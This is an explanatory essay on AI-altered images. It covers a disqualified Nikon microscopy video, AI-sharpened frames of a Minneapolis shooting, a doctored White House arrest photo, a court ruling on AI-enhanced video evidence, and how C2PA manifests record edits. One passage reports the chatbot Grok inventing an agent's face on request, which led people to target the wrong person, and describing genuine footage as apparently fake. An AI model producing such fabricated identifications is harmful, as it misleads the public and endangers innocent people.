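The photographer can crop out the litter bin instead of using generative fill, because it stands at the edge of the frame and the rules allow cropping to remove extraneous details. If the bin stood between the woman and one of the officers, it would have to stay.

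## The Nikon microscopy video and the Maryland State Fair ram

World Press Photo's rules list particular tools and shooting modes. The rule for Small World in Motion, Nikon's annual contest for videos taken through a microscope, is much shorter: it bans "AI generated videos" and lets Nikon ask for the original. In September 2026 Nikon held that the winning video complied, but on October 9 it announced that the video did not. Meanwhile, an AI-altered picture of a ram had won first prize at the Maryland State Fair, in a category that allowed embellishment.

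### The winning video

The contest accepts any movie or time-lapse sequence taken through a microscope. A panel of experts judges entries on originality, informational content, technical proficiency and visual impact, according to Nikon Small World's *Small World in Motion*. The 2026 contest had 347 entrants from 40 countries. First prize went to Ning Xu, an optical engineer at Tsinghua University in Beijing, for a video that Nikon Small World presented under the title *Abnormal beating of airway cilia from a child with Primary Ciliary Dyskinesia* (2026).

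Cilia are tiny hair-like structures on the cells lining the airways that beat to clear mucus from the lungs. In primary ciliary dyskinesia (PCD), a rare genetic disorder, they do not beat properly. News organizations reported the video as a recording of a patient's cells. In the CNN story *Astonishing footage of abnormal cell movement in lungs*, Finlay and Reck (2026) said it captured "intricate cell movement in a child" with the disorder.

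Within two days, microscopists and cilia specialists were publicly asking what the video showed. One of the first was Robert Hirst, who leads scientific work at a PCD diagnosis center in Leicester, England. Hirst told Khedkar (2026) for *Nikon Disqualifies Winning Video Over AI Use After Weeks of Controversy*, a report in The Scientist, that he had spent 20 years diagnosing PCD from the speed, waveform and length of patients' cilia and the size and shape of their cells. He said the cilia in the video "look nothing like those from PCD patients."

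Edward Phelps, an associate professor at the University of Florida, noticed problems that a non-specialist could see. In a LinkedIn comment quoted in Slashdot's *Researcher, Dartmouth Professor and Provost Face Accusations of Secretly Using AI* (2026), he wrote that "purple structures pop in and out of existence" and that green cilia appeared from nowhere.

The most detailed objections are in *Open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion* (Mill, Manion, Dixon and colleagues, 2026), dated October 6 and written by scientists, clinicians and patient groups. They explain that real airway cells are columns, narrow at the base and broad at the top, where each carries hundreds of cilia. The cells in the video had a different shape, and their cilia looked about ten times as long as the apparent nuclei below them. A real airway cilium is 6 to 7 micrometers long and the nucleus 8 to 10, so the ratio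 of cilium length to nucleus length in the video was more than ten times too large.

Until September 24, the video had no scale bar, so viewers could not easily check sizes. Cilia experts and former contest judges could not tell whether the video showed patient tissue, lab-grown cells, or one cell copied many times to fill the frame.

These errors are strong evidence that the video misrepresented airway cells, but weaker evidence of how that happened. Hirst concluded that AI had generated the video, but software that redrew a genuine recording badly enough could have produced the same errors.

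Ian Donovan, a student at UT Southwestern Medical Center, ran the video through Google's Gemini assistant, which reported a SynthID watermark, an invisible pattern that Google's AI tools put into their output. TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title after scientists spot telltale signs* (2026) calls the watermark "more damning" than the visible errors. It suggests that an AI model produced or altered at least part of the video. But Xu acknowledged using AI, so the watermark fits his account about as well as it fits Hirst's.

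### Nikon changes its decision

In a LinkedIn post that he later deleted, Xu wrote that he had used AI only in post-processing, to "distinguish and visualize features" in grayscale images from his microscope. He said AI had not generated the video, the cilia or their movement. He also said the regions beneath the cilia were "rendered", mainly to improve the visual presentation.

Nikon at first agreed with Xu. Khedkar reports that it described his use of AI as "enhancement of microscopy-generated source data, not for image generation from scratch", and considered this within the rules. As criticism continued, Nikon changed the caption to call the video a rendition and promised to review the entry and its own AI policy. By October 1 it was "carefully re-reviewing" the material from its initial vetting and technical documents from Xu, who was cooperating.

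The specialists wanted to see the grayscale sequence from before the AI rendering. Xu had called it the right reference for how the cilia moved, but three weeks after the award nobody outside the review had been able to examine it. Pleasantine Mill, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, asked colleagues in *Please sign and share* (2026) to sign the letter before she sent it on October 13.

Nikon Small World acted first, announcing on October 9 that it had re-evaluated the video, consulted judges, and found that the entry "did not comply with the competition rules regarding generative AI". First prize passed to Nguyen Nam Nhat of Vietnam, for a video of a roundworm and a single-celled organism. Nikon said the decision was not a judgment of Xu's intent or scientific work, and that the company needed to revisit its rules and evaluation procedures.

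Nikon did not explain which part of the video had broken the rule. AI might have generated the cilia, or only the cells beneath them, or Nikon might have decided that any generative rendering broke the rule. Nikon also did not say whether the grayscale recording supported the movement in the finished video. When Khedkar asked about the review, a spokesperson declined to give details of the checks or the discussions with Xu and the judges.

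Some coverage therefore claimed more than Nikon had. *Nikon disqualifies scientific photography contest winner over generative AI use* (2026), a bdnews24 story based on BBC reporting, says that experts "discovered the entry was created using generative artificial intelligence". That may be true, but Nikon's notice establishes only that the video broke a rule about generative AI. The story also reports that Xu believed he had stayed within the contest's boundaries.

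Xu's belief was not unreasonable. A ban on AI-generated videos clearly covers a video made from a typed prompt, but it leaves open whether someone may record cells through a microscope and then have a model redraw part of the picture. Mill and colleagues call Nikon's rule "clear", yet they also ask Nikon to specify which AI methods entrants may use, which would hardly be necessary if the rule were clear. A separate competition, the Nikon Photo Contest, also bans AI-generated entries but explicitly lets people use AI to edit pictures they have taken. Someone who knew that rule could easily have assumed that Small World in Motion worked the same way.

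### Starting from a real recording

Nikon's first position was that AI had enhanced the video if the input was a real microscope recording, and that only a video made "from scratch" would count as generated. By that standard, the first seven edits to the courthouse photograph, including the tears, would count as enhancement because each starts from the camera's file. Only the scene made entirely from a prompt would count as generated.

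Nikon could have replied that adding tears isn't enhancement. That is surely right, but the reason is what the finished picture shows, since the tears and the corrected white balance both started from the same real photograph. Once Nikon relied on the word "enhancement", it needed a way to compare the output with the recording, not just knowledge that a recording existed.

Coloring, for example, can be harmless or can change what a video appears to show. Microscopists routinely add false color to grayscale images, and Mill and colleagues call the practice "normal and expected". In the simplest version, a program turns each level of gray into a particular shade of green, which adds no structures and is easy to reverse.

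Xu described a more ambitious task. To "distinguish" features, a model has to assign gray patches to particular structures, which is a claim about biology. The apparent nuclei in the video were blue, as nuclei are when stained with the common dyes DAPI and Hoechst. Both experts and lay viewers would take the blue shapes for nuclei. If the model had colored some other specks blue, it would have given viewers false information about the cell without inventing any objects.

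A generative model can also redraw the structures while it colors them. If it processes a noisy recording one frame at a time, it may draw a faint patch sharply as part of a cell in one frame and remove it as noise in the next. The structure would then appear and disappear during playback, much as Phelps described. A better model would compare neighboring frames and keep the structure in place, but this would remove the flicker that warns viewers of a problem without making the structure any more real.

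Movement is even harder to check. A cilium might lean left in one recorded frame and right in the next. If software generates several frames in between to smooth the motion, the cilium could swing across stiffly or curl like a whip, and both versions would match the two recorded frames exactly. But the path it takes is part of the waveform, which Hirst uses for diagnosis. So a video could contain every recorded frame, unaltered, and still show a kind of beating that the microscope never recorded.

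Nobody outside the review knows whether Xu's software did anything like this, and he denies that AI generated the movement. Mill and colleagues asked for the grayscale sequence, the recorded frame rate and the playback rate, which would have helped specialists find out.

They propose distinguishing "transforming what was recorded" from "generating what was not". This works better than Nikon's first test because it concerns the output. It would allow the courthouse picture's corrected brightness and blurred bystander, and it would forbid the extended frame, the missing bin and the tears. Noise reduction and upscaling are still hard to classify. The letter accepts AI that improves "signal to noise", although such software also estimates part of its output.

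The specialists' request for the original recording partly makes up for this. With both versions, experts can check whether the original supports a particular cilium or nucleus, without first agreeing on a general definition of enhancement. World Press Photo requires original files from its finalists for much the same purpose, whereas Nikon's rule only gives it the right to ask for them.

Comparing the video with the grayscale sequence would test the AI rendering but not the reconstruction before it. Xu called the sequence "reconstructed" from super-resolution optical imaging. In microscopy, "super-resolution" refers to optical techniques that reveal finer detail than an ordinary light microscope can, not to AI upscaling, but many of these techniques compute each image from several exposures. The letter therefore also asked Nikon to publish the methods, from the sample and its labeling to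 the reconstruction steps.

### The ram

Guy Alston's "The R.A.M." took first place in "Neon Lights", a special category at the Maryland State Fair, in August 2026. Bensimon (2026) reported in The Baltimore Banner article *An AI-altered photo of a ram won a Maryland State Fair contest* that the category allowed pictures to be "embellished". The award caused an outcry that led to new rules on generative AI.

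Embellishing a picture ordinarily means adding something to it, so a photographer who painted glowing horns on a ram by hand would seem to fit the category. "Embellished" sets no obvious limit on the tool or the amount of alteration. Taken literally, it would allow all seven edits to the courthouse photograph, though probably not a scene generated without any photograph. As with Nikon's rule, entrants had to guess how much a model was allowed to contribute.

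Fstoppers suggests that banning AI in categories that already permit heavy editing may sometimes protect the interests of photographers who are used to particular tools. A more generous explanation is that a contest compares people's skill, and someone who spent an evening arranging colored lights may fairly object to competing against someone who typed a request. That is a good reason to restrict generative AI or give it a separate category, just as a cycling race can exclude electric motors without suggesting that their riders are lying. It has little to do with deception, because a visitor who knows that entrants may embellish their pictures has no reason to treat one as a record of a particular animal.

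### Pictures that people use as data

An example from Fstoppers helps explain why the Nikon video was more serious. Changing an animal's color can falsify a picture if people use the color to identify the species, while adjusting white balance to convey a mood may be acceptable interpretation. A purple ram in a neon-themed contest misleads nobody about sheep, but the same picture would be an error in a guide to sheep breeds.

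The details that made the PCD video attractive also carried medical information. Specialists used the regions beneath the cilia, which Xu may have regarded as a backdrop, to judge the scale and identify the cells. Cilia can look normal in PCD even when they move abnormally, so anyone learning about the disease from a video needs the movement to be accurate. Mill and colleagues worried that the winning entry would define what PCD "looks like" for the public and for clinicians who had never seen a case.

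Small World in Motion is awkward to regulate because it rewards both information and visual impact. Nikon says its competitions celebrate imaging that is "both scientific and artistic in nature". The medical caption presented this entry mainly as science. If Nikon had presented it from the start as an artist's rendering based on a microscope recording, viewers would have had much less reason to rely on the details, though the entry might still have broken the contest's rule.

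Changing the caption later was a poor substitute because news organizations had already distributed the video, and a correction on Nikon's website does not reach every copy. The website's own headline still described the footage as coming from a child as of the letter's date. A contest that wants both kinds of entry could judge them separately and require the original recording before announcing any winner that it presents as scientific evidence.

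## AI-sharpened images of the Minneapolis shooting

On January 24, 2026, federal immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, on a street in Minneapolis. Several bystanders filmed the shooting, but their videos were shaky and grainy. By the next day, people were sharing a much sharper picture that someone had made by running a blurry video frame through an AI tool.

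The Department of Homeland Security said Alex Pretti had approached officers with a handgun and that they fired in self-defense, according to Briceño's article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (2026). Authenticated footage shows him holding a phone, according to The New York Times' *False Posts and Altered Images Distort Views of Minnesota Shooting* (2026). He was carrying a pistol, which he had a permit for, but had not drawn it. One agent took the pistol from him, and another then shot him repeatedly in the back.

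### From a video frame to the Senate floor

The frame comes from a video apparently shot by a woman in a pink coat, who appears in footage that others filmed from across the street. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, an article for the website Lead Stories, found the frame 1 minute and 3 seconds into a copy that Drop Site News posted. When the frame is enlarged, Pretti and the agents are dark and very blurred.

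Thompson laid the AI version over the original. In the AI version, the agent kneeling beside Pretti has no head and no hands. Another agent's hand is where the head should be, detailed enough to show a wedding band. A boot has turned into something like a chunk of ice, and a pile of metal objects lies under one of the agents. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) points out that the general shapes otherwise match the video. This is what one would expect if somebody had asked a model to sharpen the frame.

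Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told AFP that his company GetReal Security had also concluded that the picture was an AI enhancement of a real frame (Roley, *AI-enhanced image depicting shooting of Minnesota nurse includes hallucinations*). Google's Gemini assistant detected a SynthID watermark when Briceño uploaded the picture. The watermark is good evidence that a Google tool made or edited the picture, but it doesn't show what the user asked for, and nobody seems to have published the prompt.

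On January 25 Raymond "Tony" Thomas, a retired US general, posted the picture on X without a caption, in response to a post in which Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, called Pretti a "would-be assassin". Kay Burley, a former Sky News presenter, shared it as a "deeply troubling image". When someone pointed out that it was AI-generated, she replied, "Words matter. Like the difference between photo and image." The picture also spread on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and it had more than 9 million views on X alone, according to NBC News' *AI-altered photos and videos of Minneapolis shootings blur reality*.

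Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, displayed the picture in the Senate on January 28, a day after PolitiFact had rated as false the claim that it was a real photo. While condemning the shooting, he said, "I'm going to show a photo of that scene," according to the transcript in Grabien's *Dem Sen. Durbin Used a Fake, AI Generated Image*. Two days later his office expressed regret and said staff had not realized the image "had been slightly edited", as AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) reported.

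On February 10, an apparent staffer held up the same picture at a House hearing while Representative Bennie Thompson was speaking, according to *Top Dem Uses Fabricated AI Photo Of ICE* (2026) in The Federalist, a conservative outlet. By then, several fact-checkers had debunked the picture and a senator had publicly expressed regret for using it.

News organizations handled this picture better. No credible outlet published it as a photograph of the shooting, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo* (2026). The article ran the image beside the original frame.

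### The object in Pretti's hand

Some people said the sharpened picture showed a gun in Pretti's right hand. Briceño describes the object as "something resembling a handgun". Roley says the object is still blurred in the AI version, and that authentic footage shows a phone on that side. These descriptions are compatible, because a dark blur in an otherwise crisp picture can easily look like a gun to someone who has just read that Pretti was armed.

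There is no good evidence that anyone deliberately put a gun there. A person who wanted to incriminate Pretti would probably have drawn a clearer one and would not have left an agent without a head. Thompson's frame-by-frame review found that an agent in a gray coat had already taken Pretti's pistol by this moment.

Some of the confusion comes from other pictures. The New York Times describes one that somebody edited to show Pretti pointing a gun at an agent, which is plain fabrication, and another that somebody put through Gemini, supposedly to sharpen it, which changed Pretti's face and removed a gun from an agent's hand. The Gemini image is probably not the one Durbin used, because his shows an agent pointing a gun.

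In a video posted on Facebook on January 28, Pretti's pistol seems to go off while an agent carries it away. Some people thought such a misfire had startled the other agents into shooting. In *Fact Check*, another Lead Stories article, Duke (2026) compares this video with the real one, which shows no muzzle flash, smoke or sparks. Duke takes no position on whether the pistol fired.

MS NOW, the cable channel formerly called MSNBC, aired a version of Pretti's official staff photograph in which AI had broadened his shoulders, tanned his skin and made his nose less prominent. The channel told the fact-checking site Snopes that it had taken the picture from the internet without realizing it was edited. PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026) reports that the Daily Mail and International Business Times ran it too. The source was a poor-quality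 photo of a photo, so whoever edited it probably just wanted a cleaner copy. The garbled embroidery on Pretti's shirt could have alerted an editor, but it is much harder to notice than a missing head.

### Why good faith does not help

If the blurry frame is consistent with both a phone and a gun, upscaling cannot reveal which one Pretti was holding. This is true even though whoever sharpened the frame may well have wanted people to see the killing more clearly.

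People also tend to sharpen a picture because they can't make out something important. If the video had clearly shown Pretti's hand, there would have been little to argue about and little reason to use an upscaler. The disputed details are therefore the ones the model fills in with the most guesswork.

Making a sharpened image look realistic adds to the error. *When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch's guide for defense lawyers, cites a 2024 proof that a restoration model with perfectly realistic output has at least twice the unavoidable uncertainty of the problem. For example, suppose a pixel's true brightness is equally likely to be 0 or 100. A program that always outputs 50 produces a blurry result with a squared error of 2,500. A program that outputs 0 or 100 at random produces a sharp result, but it is off by 100 half the time, so its average squared error is 5,000.

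Viewers can tell from a missing head that something is wrong with the image, but a gun-shaped blur looks like an ordinary part of the scene. A better model would probably have drawn the agent's head, and the picture would have fooled more people without showing the hand any more accurately.

People who share such a picture can't control how others use it either. Durbin used this one to condemn the shooting. Roley found that some people used it to criticize the agents' use of force, while others used it to justify the shooting, saying it proved that Pretti was pulling out a weapon.

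Earlier that month, X users had asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" the masked immigration agent who shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis on January 7. Farid told NPR (2026) that an enhanced face may be "visually clear, but that may also be devoid of reality". The Star Tribune reports that the invented face did not match the agent's and led people to target the wrong person.

Full Fact confirms that genuine videos show Pretti falling beside an agent who is holding a handgun, so the sharpened picture was arguably right about the main point. But viewers could already learn that from the blurry video. The sharpened version added only the details people disputed, and the frame provided no evidence for them.

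More footage settled the argument. EBU Spotlight's *Dispatch*, a newsletter from the European Broadcasting Union, reports that verification teams synchronized eyewitness videos from different angles, and that these showed Pretti holding a phone. Some people dismissed genuine videos of Pretti as AI-generated, and NBC News found that Grok's replies to users described one of them as apparently fake.

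### The Puloka ruling

Two years earlier, a court in Washington State had refused to let a jury see an AI-sharpened video. Prosecutors had charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a shooting in 2021. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of it on an iPhone, and that video was already in evidence. The defense also wanted to show a version that its expert had processed with Adobe Premiere Pro and the upscaling program Topaz Video AI.

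The expert made videos and films for a living and had no forensic training. Resch recounts that the expert, when cross-examined, did not know what footage the company had used to train the model or whether the program used generative AI. The prosecution's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the new version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so the software had supplied most of what the jury would see. The software had also altered shapes and colors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*.

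Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video on March 29, 2024. Washington uses the *Frye* test, which requires a new scientific technique to be generally accepted by the relevant experts. McCullough held that those experts were forensic video analysts, not people who produce commercial videos. Forensic analysts had not peer-reviewed the program, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it.

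He also found that the video did not meet the state's requirement that expert evidence be reliable and helpful. He thought the danger of confusing the jury and starting a "trial within a trial" about the software outweighed any value the video had. He wrote that the program used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown".

This test judges the method, but more carefully than asking whether somebody used AI. Ordinary enlargement also creates new pixels. Forensic analysts accept methods such as bicubic interpolation, which calculates each new pixel from its neighbors with a published formula, because another analyst can repeat the calculation and get the same result. McCullough could exclude the Topaz version without deciding which of its details were false.

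The jury saw the original video and convicted Puloka in May 2024. A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, but as of December 2025, Resch knew of no published US decision approving video enhanced with generative AI as trial evidence. The Star Tribune goes further, saying the sharpened Pretti picture would never be admissible. That is probably right about this picture, but McCullough relied partly on the absence of testing, so a party with a validated program would have a better argument.

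Topaz's chief executive, Eric Yang, seems to share some of the court's caution. He told anlen and Cizek, in *AI Enhancement Isn’t Assistance—It’s Reconstruction, And That Changes Everything*, that enhancement synthesizes detail and does not "find" it, and urged care with forensic material.

The federal courts have not yet adopted their own rule for AI evidence. In 2025 the committee that drafts their evidence rules published a proposed Rule 707, which would hold AI output to the reliability standard for expert testimony even if no expert presents it. The committee rewrote the proposal in May 2026 but did not recommend adopting it (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and it would require notice to the other side. In June the committee's parent body sent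 the rule back for further study, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law estimated in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

Puloka's lawyers called an expert, so the existing rules were enough for the video. Rule 707 is for parties who don't call one, such as a party whose witness merely pressed an "enhance" button. The draft's definition of AI is arguably broad enough to cover an upscaler. The committee is studying deepfakes, meaning fakes passed off as genuine, as a separate problem. The Pretti picture could raise either problem. A lawyer who disclosed the sharpening would have to show that the method was reliable. One who mistook the picture for an ordinary photograph, as Durbin's staff did, would face a challenge to its authenticity.

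### The White House arrest photograph

On January 22, two days before Pretti's death, the White House posted a picture on X that showed Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, weeping as an officer led her away, though she had not wept. Federal authorities had arrested her over a protest that disrupted a church service in St. Paul. The alteration is almost identical to edit 7 to the courthouse photograph.

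Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, posted the original, which shows Levy Armstrong with a neutral expression, at 10:21 that morning, Eastern time. The White House posted its version at 10:54, with a caption calling her a "far-left agitator". *FACT FOCUS*, an Associated Press fact check in the San Mateo Daily Journal, noted that the officer's badge and the lights behind a curtain are in the same positions in both pictures, so they are not photographs of two different moments. Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026), and the Star Tribune reports that the video of the arrest showed no tears.

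Identifying the tool was harder. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) first reported that Google's checker had found a SynthID watermark, but a later test with the checker indicated that the picture was authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy. The conflicting results didn't affect the main conclusion that the photo was doctored, because anyone could compare the White House's picture with Noem's.

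Officials did not apologize. Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered picture, CBS News reported, and when the network asked whether the White House had altered it, the press office replied with a link to a post in which Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, had written, "The memes will continue." NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* observed that the picture was highly realistic and carried no watermark or other sign of alteration. It could therefore deceive people in a way that a meme everybody recognizes as a joke may not. It appeared half an hour after a cabinet secretary had posted the real picture.

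The edit in the White House picture replaced Levy Armstrong's already visible expression with a different one rather than making anything clearer. The sharpened Pretti frame, by contrast, filled in something the camera had failed to record. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defense lawyer, told The Intercept that the altered picture made Levy Armstrong look weak and scared, which some people might interpret as guilt.

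### What the labels told viewers

X's community notes, which users write and rate, eventually appeared on the sharpened frame and the arrest photograph. The table compares the labels on four of the altered items with what AI had changed in each.

| Item | Main error | Label | Would "AI-enhanced" have warned viewers of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpened frame of the shooting | Invented body parts, and a blur that some took for a gun | X note that AI had enhanced it | Only in general terms; not about the hand |
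| Video of the pistol firing | Invented flash, smoke and sparks | "AI enhanced" in the caption and, apparently, in a community note | No |
| Portrait on MS NOW | Changed face and build | None from the channel, which did not know | Not that his appearance had changed |
| White House arrest photograph | Invented tears | None at first; later an X note about the change | No |

The video is the clearest failure, because the person who posted it disclosed the use of AI. The caption said that AI "enhances the visuals of the bullet" to make it visible, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that the bullet and the flash were in the original video but hard to see. NBC News reports more than 44 million views for what appears to be the same post.

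Duke argues that the right label was "AI-generated", because the video added things that were not in the original. By that standard the sharpened frame was AI-generated too, since it shows a wedding band that nobody can see in the original. Yet Lead Stories called it "AI-enhanced". Duke took the definitions from the glossary of a company that sells AI video tools, which is a weak basis for a standard. "AI-generated" could also mislead people by suggesting that agents never struggled with Pretti.

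Labeling the White House picture "AI-enhanced" would have misled viewers by implying that Levy Armstrong's tears were real and that AI had only made them easier to see. The X note, as reported by The Minnesota Star Tribune, was much better because it explained that the alteration made Levy Armstrong "appear to be in distress", so readers knew which part of the picture to disbelieve. That explanation would have been just as accurate if someone had painted the tears by hand.

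A comparable note on the sharpened frame might have read, "AI made this from a blurry video. Other footage shows a phone in his right hand." A platform could have added the first sentence automatically after detecting Google's watermark, but somebody would have had to check the other videos to write the second.

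## How C2PA records edits to an image

The X note on the White House picture worked because someone had the original and could describe the difference. An editing program always has the original, so in principle it could write such a note as the user works. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for such records, which it publicly calls Content Credentials. More than 500 members support the standard, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026).

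C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a white paper dated July 30, explains how to apply version 2.4 of the technical specification to AI-generated and AI-edited files. Its guidance is for developers, and the specification takes precedence where the two differ.

### From a picture to a signed manifest

A *manifest* records one stage of a picture's history. A camera can write one when it takes a picture, and an editing program can add another when the user exports an edited version. A manifest contains statements about the file, called *assertions*. One lists the edits, and another contains a *hash*, a short code that the program calculates from the file's bytes. If a single pixel changes, so does the code. The manifest is usually stored inside the picture file, so the calculation skips the manifest's own bytes.

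The program also hashes each assertion, collects those hashes in a *claim*, and signs the claim with a private cryptographic key. If someone later changes "edited" to "cropped" in the list of edits, the hash of that assertion will no longer match the one in the claim. If they alter the claim too, the signature will fail, because they don't have the key. These checks can show that nobody has changed the picture or the record since the program signed it, but not that the record was accurate in the first place.

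The manifest also lists *ingredients*, the material that went into the picture. If an editor opens and changes a photograph, the program records the photograph with the relationship `parentOf`. It records a picture pasted into another as `componentOf`, and a prompt or reference image given to an AI model as `inputTo`. If the original has its own manifest, the program normally keeps that manifest in the new file, so a reader can follow the chain back to the camera. C2PA gives the example of a newspaper's media desk that crops a photograph from a C2PA-enabled camera and darkens its edges. The new manifest lists the opening of the file, the crop and the darkening, and points to the camera's original.

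### Actions and source types

C2PA records each edit as an *action*. Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification (May 2025) defines more than two dozen actions. Opening an existing file is `c2pa.opened`, cropping is `c2pa.cropped`, and changing tone or saturation is `c2pa.adjustedColor`. Creating a new file is `c2pa.created`, whether a camera, a person or a model made it.

C2PA records general editing as `c2pa.edited`, which covers "editorial transformations of the content", and non-editorial changes such as noise reduction and sharpening as `c2pa.enhanced`. This separates enhancement from other editing, but which label an edit gets depends on the editing program. A developer might reasonably put an AI sharpening tool under `c2pa.enhanced` because people use it to sharpen pictures. Its edits would then be labeled `c2pa.enhanced` even when the tool invented a wedding band, as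 one did in the Minneapolis picture.

The names for edits change over time. Under version 2.2, programs should no longer write `c2pa.color_adjustments`, the older name for color changes, but Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.79.5*, a C2PA programming kit, still defines it. Software that reads manifests therefore has to recognize both the old and new names.

An action can also have a *digital source type*, which describes how the content came about. The terms come from a vocabulary that the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) maintains for news metadata. The table lists the terms most relevant to photographs (IPTC, 2024).

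| Source type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `digitalCapture` | A camera recorded a real-life source |
| `computationalCapture` | A device merged several frames automatically, without generative AI, as in phone HDR |
| `humanEdits` | People edited the picture with non-generative tools |
| `algorithmicallyEnhanced` | An algorithm altered the picture without changing its main content, for example by sharpening |
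| `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` | Somebody edited the picture with generative AI |
| `compositeSynthetic` | Several elements, at least one of them from generative AI |
| `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A generative model made the content |

The second row would help World Press Photo's analysts, because `computationalCapture` in a phone's file would show that the phone had merged several exposures.

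IPTC has retired its term for "minor" human edits, whose example was a digitally retouched photo in a magazine. This seems wise, since people disagree about whether magazine retouching is minor, but it leaves the vocabulary with no word for the size of an edit.

### A speck and a person

A 12-megapixel photograph might be 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high. Suppose a photographer uses generative fill to remove a speck of dust that covers 40 by 40 pixels. The tool replaces 1,600 of 12 million pixels, or about 0.013 percent of the picture. A simplified manifest might look like this, with field names from C2PA but the long identifiers cut:

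```json
{
  "claim": { "claim_generator_info": "Example Editor 5.0" },
  "ingredient": {
    "dc:title": "courthouse.jpg",
    "relationship": "parentOf"
  },
  "actions": [
    { "action": "c2pa.opened", "ingredients": ["courthouse.jpg"] },
    { "action": "c2pa.edited",
      "when": "2026-12-01T10:02:00Z",
      "softwareAgent": "Example Editor 5.0",
      "digitalSourceType": "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" }
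  ],
  "hash": { "alg": "sha256", "hash": "41c7..." },
  "signature": { "subject": "Example Software Ltd" }
}
```

Now suppose the photographer leaves the speck alone and uses the same tool to insert a man beside the woman on the courthouse steps:

```json
{
  "claim": { "claim_generator_info": "Example Editor 5.0" },
  "ingredient": {
    "dc:title": "courthouse.jpg",
    "relationship": "parentOf"
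  },
  "actions": [
    { "action": "c2pa.opened", "ingredients": ["courthouse.jpg"] },
    { "action": "c2pa.edited",
      "when": "2026-12-01T10:05:00Z",
      "softwareAgent": "Example Editor 5.0",
      "digitalSourceType": "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" }
  ],
  "hash": { "alg": "sha256", "hash": "b90e..." },
  "signature": { "subject": "Example Software Ltd" }
}
```

The records of the two edits have the same action, software, source type, ingredient and signer. Their times and hashes differ, but those would also differ if the photographer had removed two specks of dust a few minutes apart. AP and Reuters let photographers remove sensor dust, at least with older tools, but inserting a man who wasn't there is about as serious a violation as a news photographer can commit. A platform that chose labels by source type alone would have to treat the two pictures alike.

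Several optional fields could distinguish the two edits. The most obvious is `changes`, which gives the area an action affected. For the speck, this would be a 40-by-40-pixel square, and for the man, perhaps a 600-by-1,500-pixel rectangle, or 7.5 percent of the picture. The C2PA white paper recommends recording the area whenever the tool can, and gives examples of a removed tree and an AI-generated vehicle. Programs may still omit the field, in which case a reader should assume that anything might have changed, according to a comment in the code hosted on Docs.rs. Without it, nobody could tell from the list of actions that the dust removal had not changed the woman's face.

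Even a precisely recorded area is only a rough guide to how much an edit matters. In a wide view of the courthouse, the woman's whole face might fit into 40 by 40 pixels, so adding tears could have the same small recorded area as removing the dust.

A `description` field could solve that problem because it accepts free text. In the white paper's tree example, the field contains "original content was a tree that was removed from the background". But a user who marks an area and clicks a button hasn't entered that information. The program could prompt the user for a description, but someone who removed a witness from a photo might enter "minor cleanup". It could use image recognition instead, which will sometimes be wrong. Platforms would also find it harder to apply a consistent rule to free text than to a fixed list of terms.

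Programs can also save the prompt as an `inputTo` ingredient. A prompt such as "Add a man in a gray coat" would reveal a lot about the edit, but a user who removes a speck may not type one. The white paper warns that prompts can contain personal information and tells developers to get consent before embedding them, so many programs will probably leave them out.

Another optional assertion, `c2pa.ai-disclosure`, names the model and can indicate how closely a person guided it. C2PA describes this as transparency "well beyond a binary 'AI-generated' label", which is fair if the question is which model somebody used. But the assertion wouldn't distinguish these two edits if the same model made both with the same degree of human control.

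The thumbnails may be more useful than any of these fields. The specification says a manifest should include or point to a small preview of each ingredient, and it can also include a preview of the finished picture. If the previews are 400 pixels wide, the speck shrinks to four pixels across and the man to 60 by 150. Someone comparing the two previews side by side would notice the man immediately and almost certainly miss the speck. That is the right result here, but a small gun could disappear from a preview just as easily.

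### How software chooses a source type

A developer who adds generative fill to an editing program has to decide which source type the program will record for those edits. The simplest approach is to assign one source type to each tool, much as Photoshop ties its automatic label to certain generative tools. The source type is then the same no matter what the tool did to a particular picture.

C2PA's guidance still leaves developers some difficult choices. The white paper uses `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` in the tree example. In another example, somebody improves an existing picture with generative AI, and the action is `c2pa.enhanced` with the source type `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`. An enhanced picture doesn't fit the definition of that type in the white paper's own table, which covers only content made entirely by a model without directly using existing media as its main input.

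C2PA may intend the source type to describe only the pixels the action contributed. That reading fits a third example, in which an editor places a generated element into a picture. But software that searches a manifest for `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` without checking which action it belongs to could label a sharpened photograph as wholly generated.

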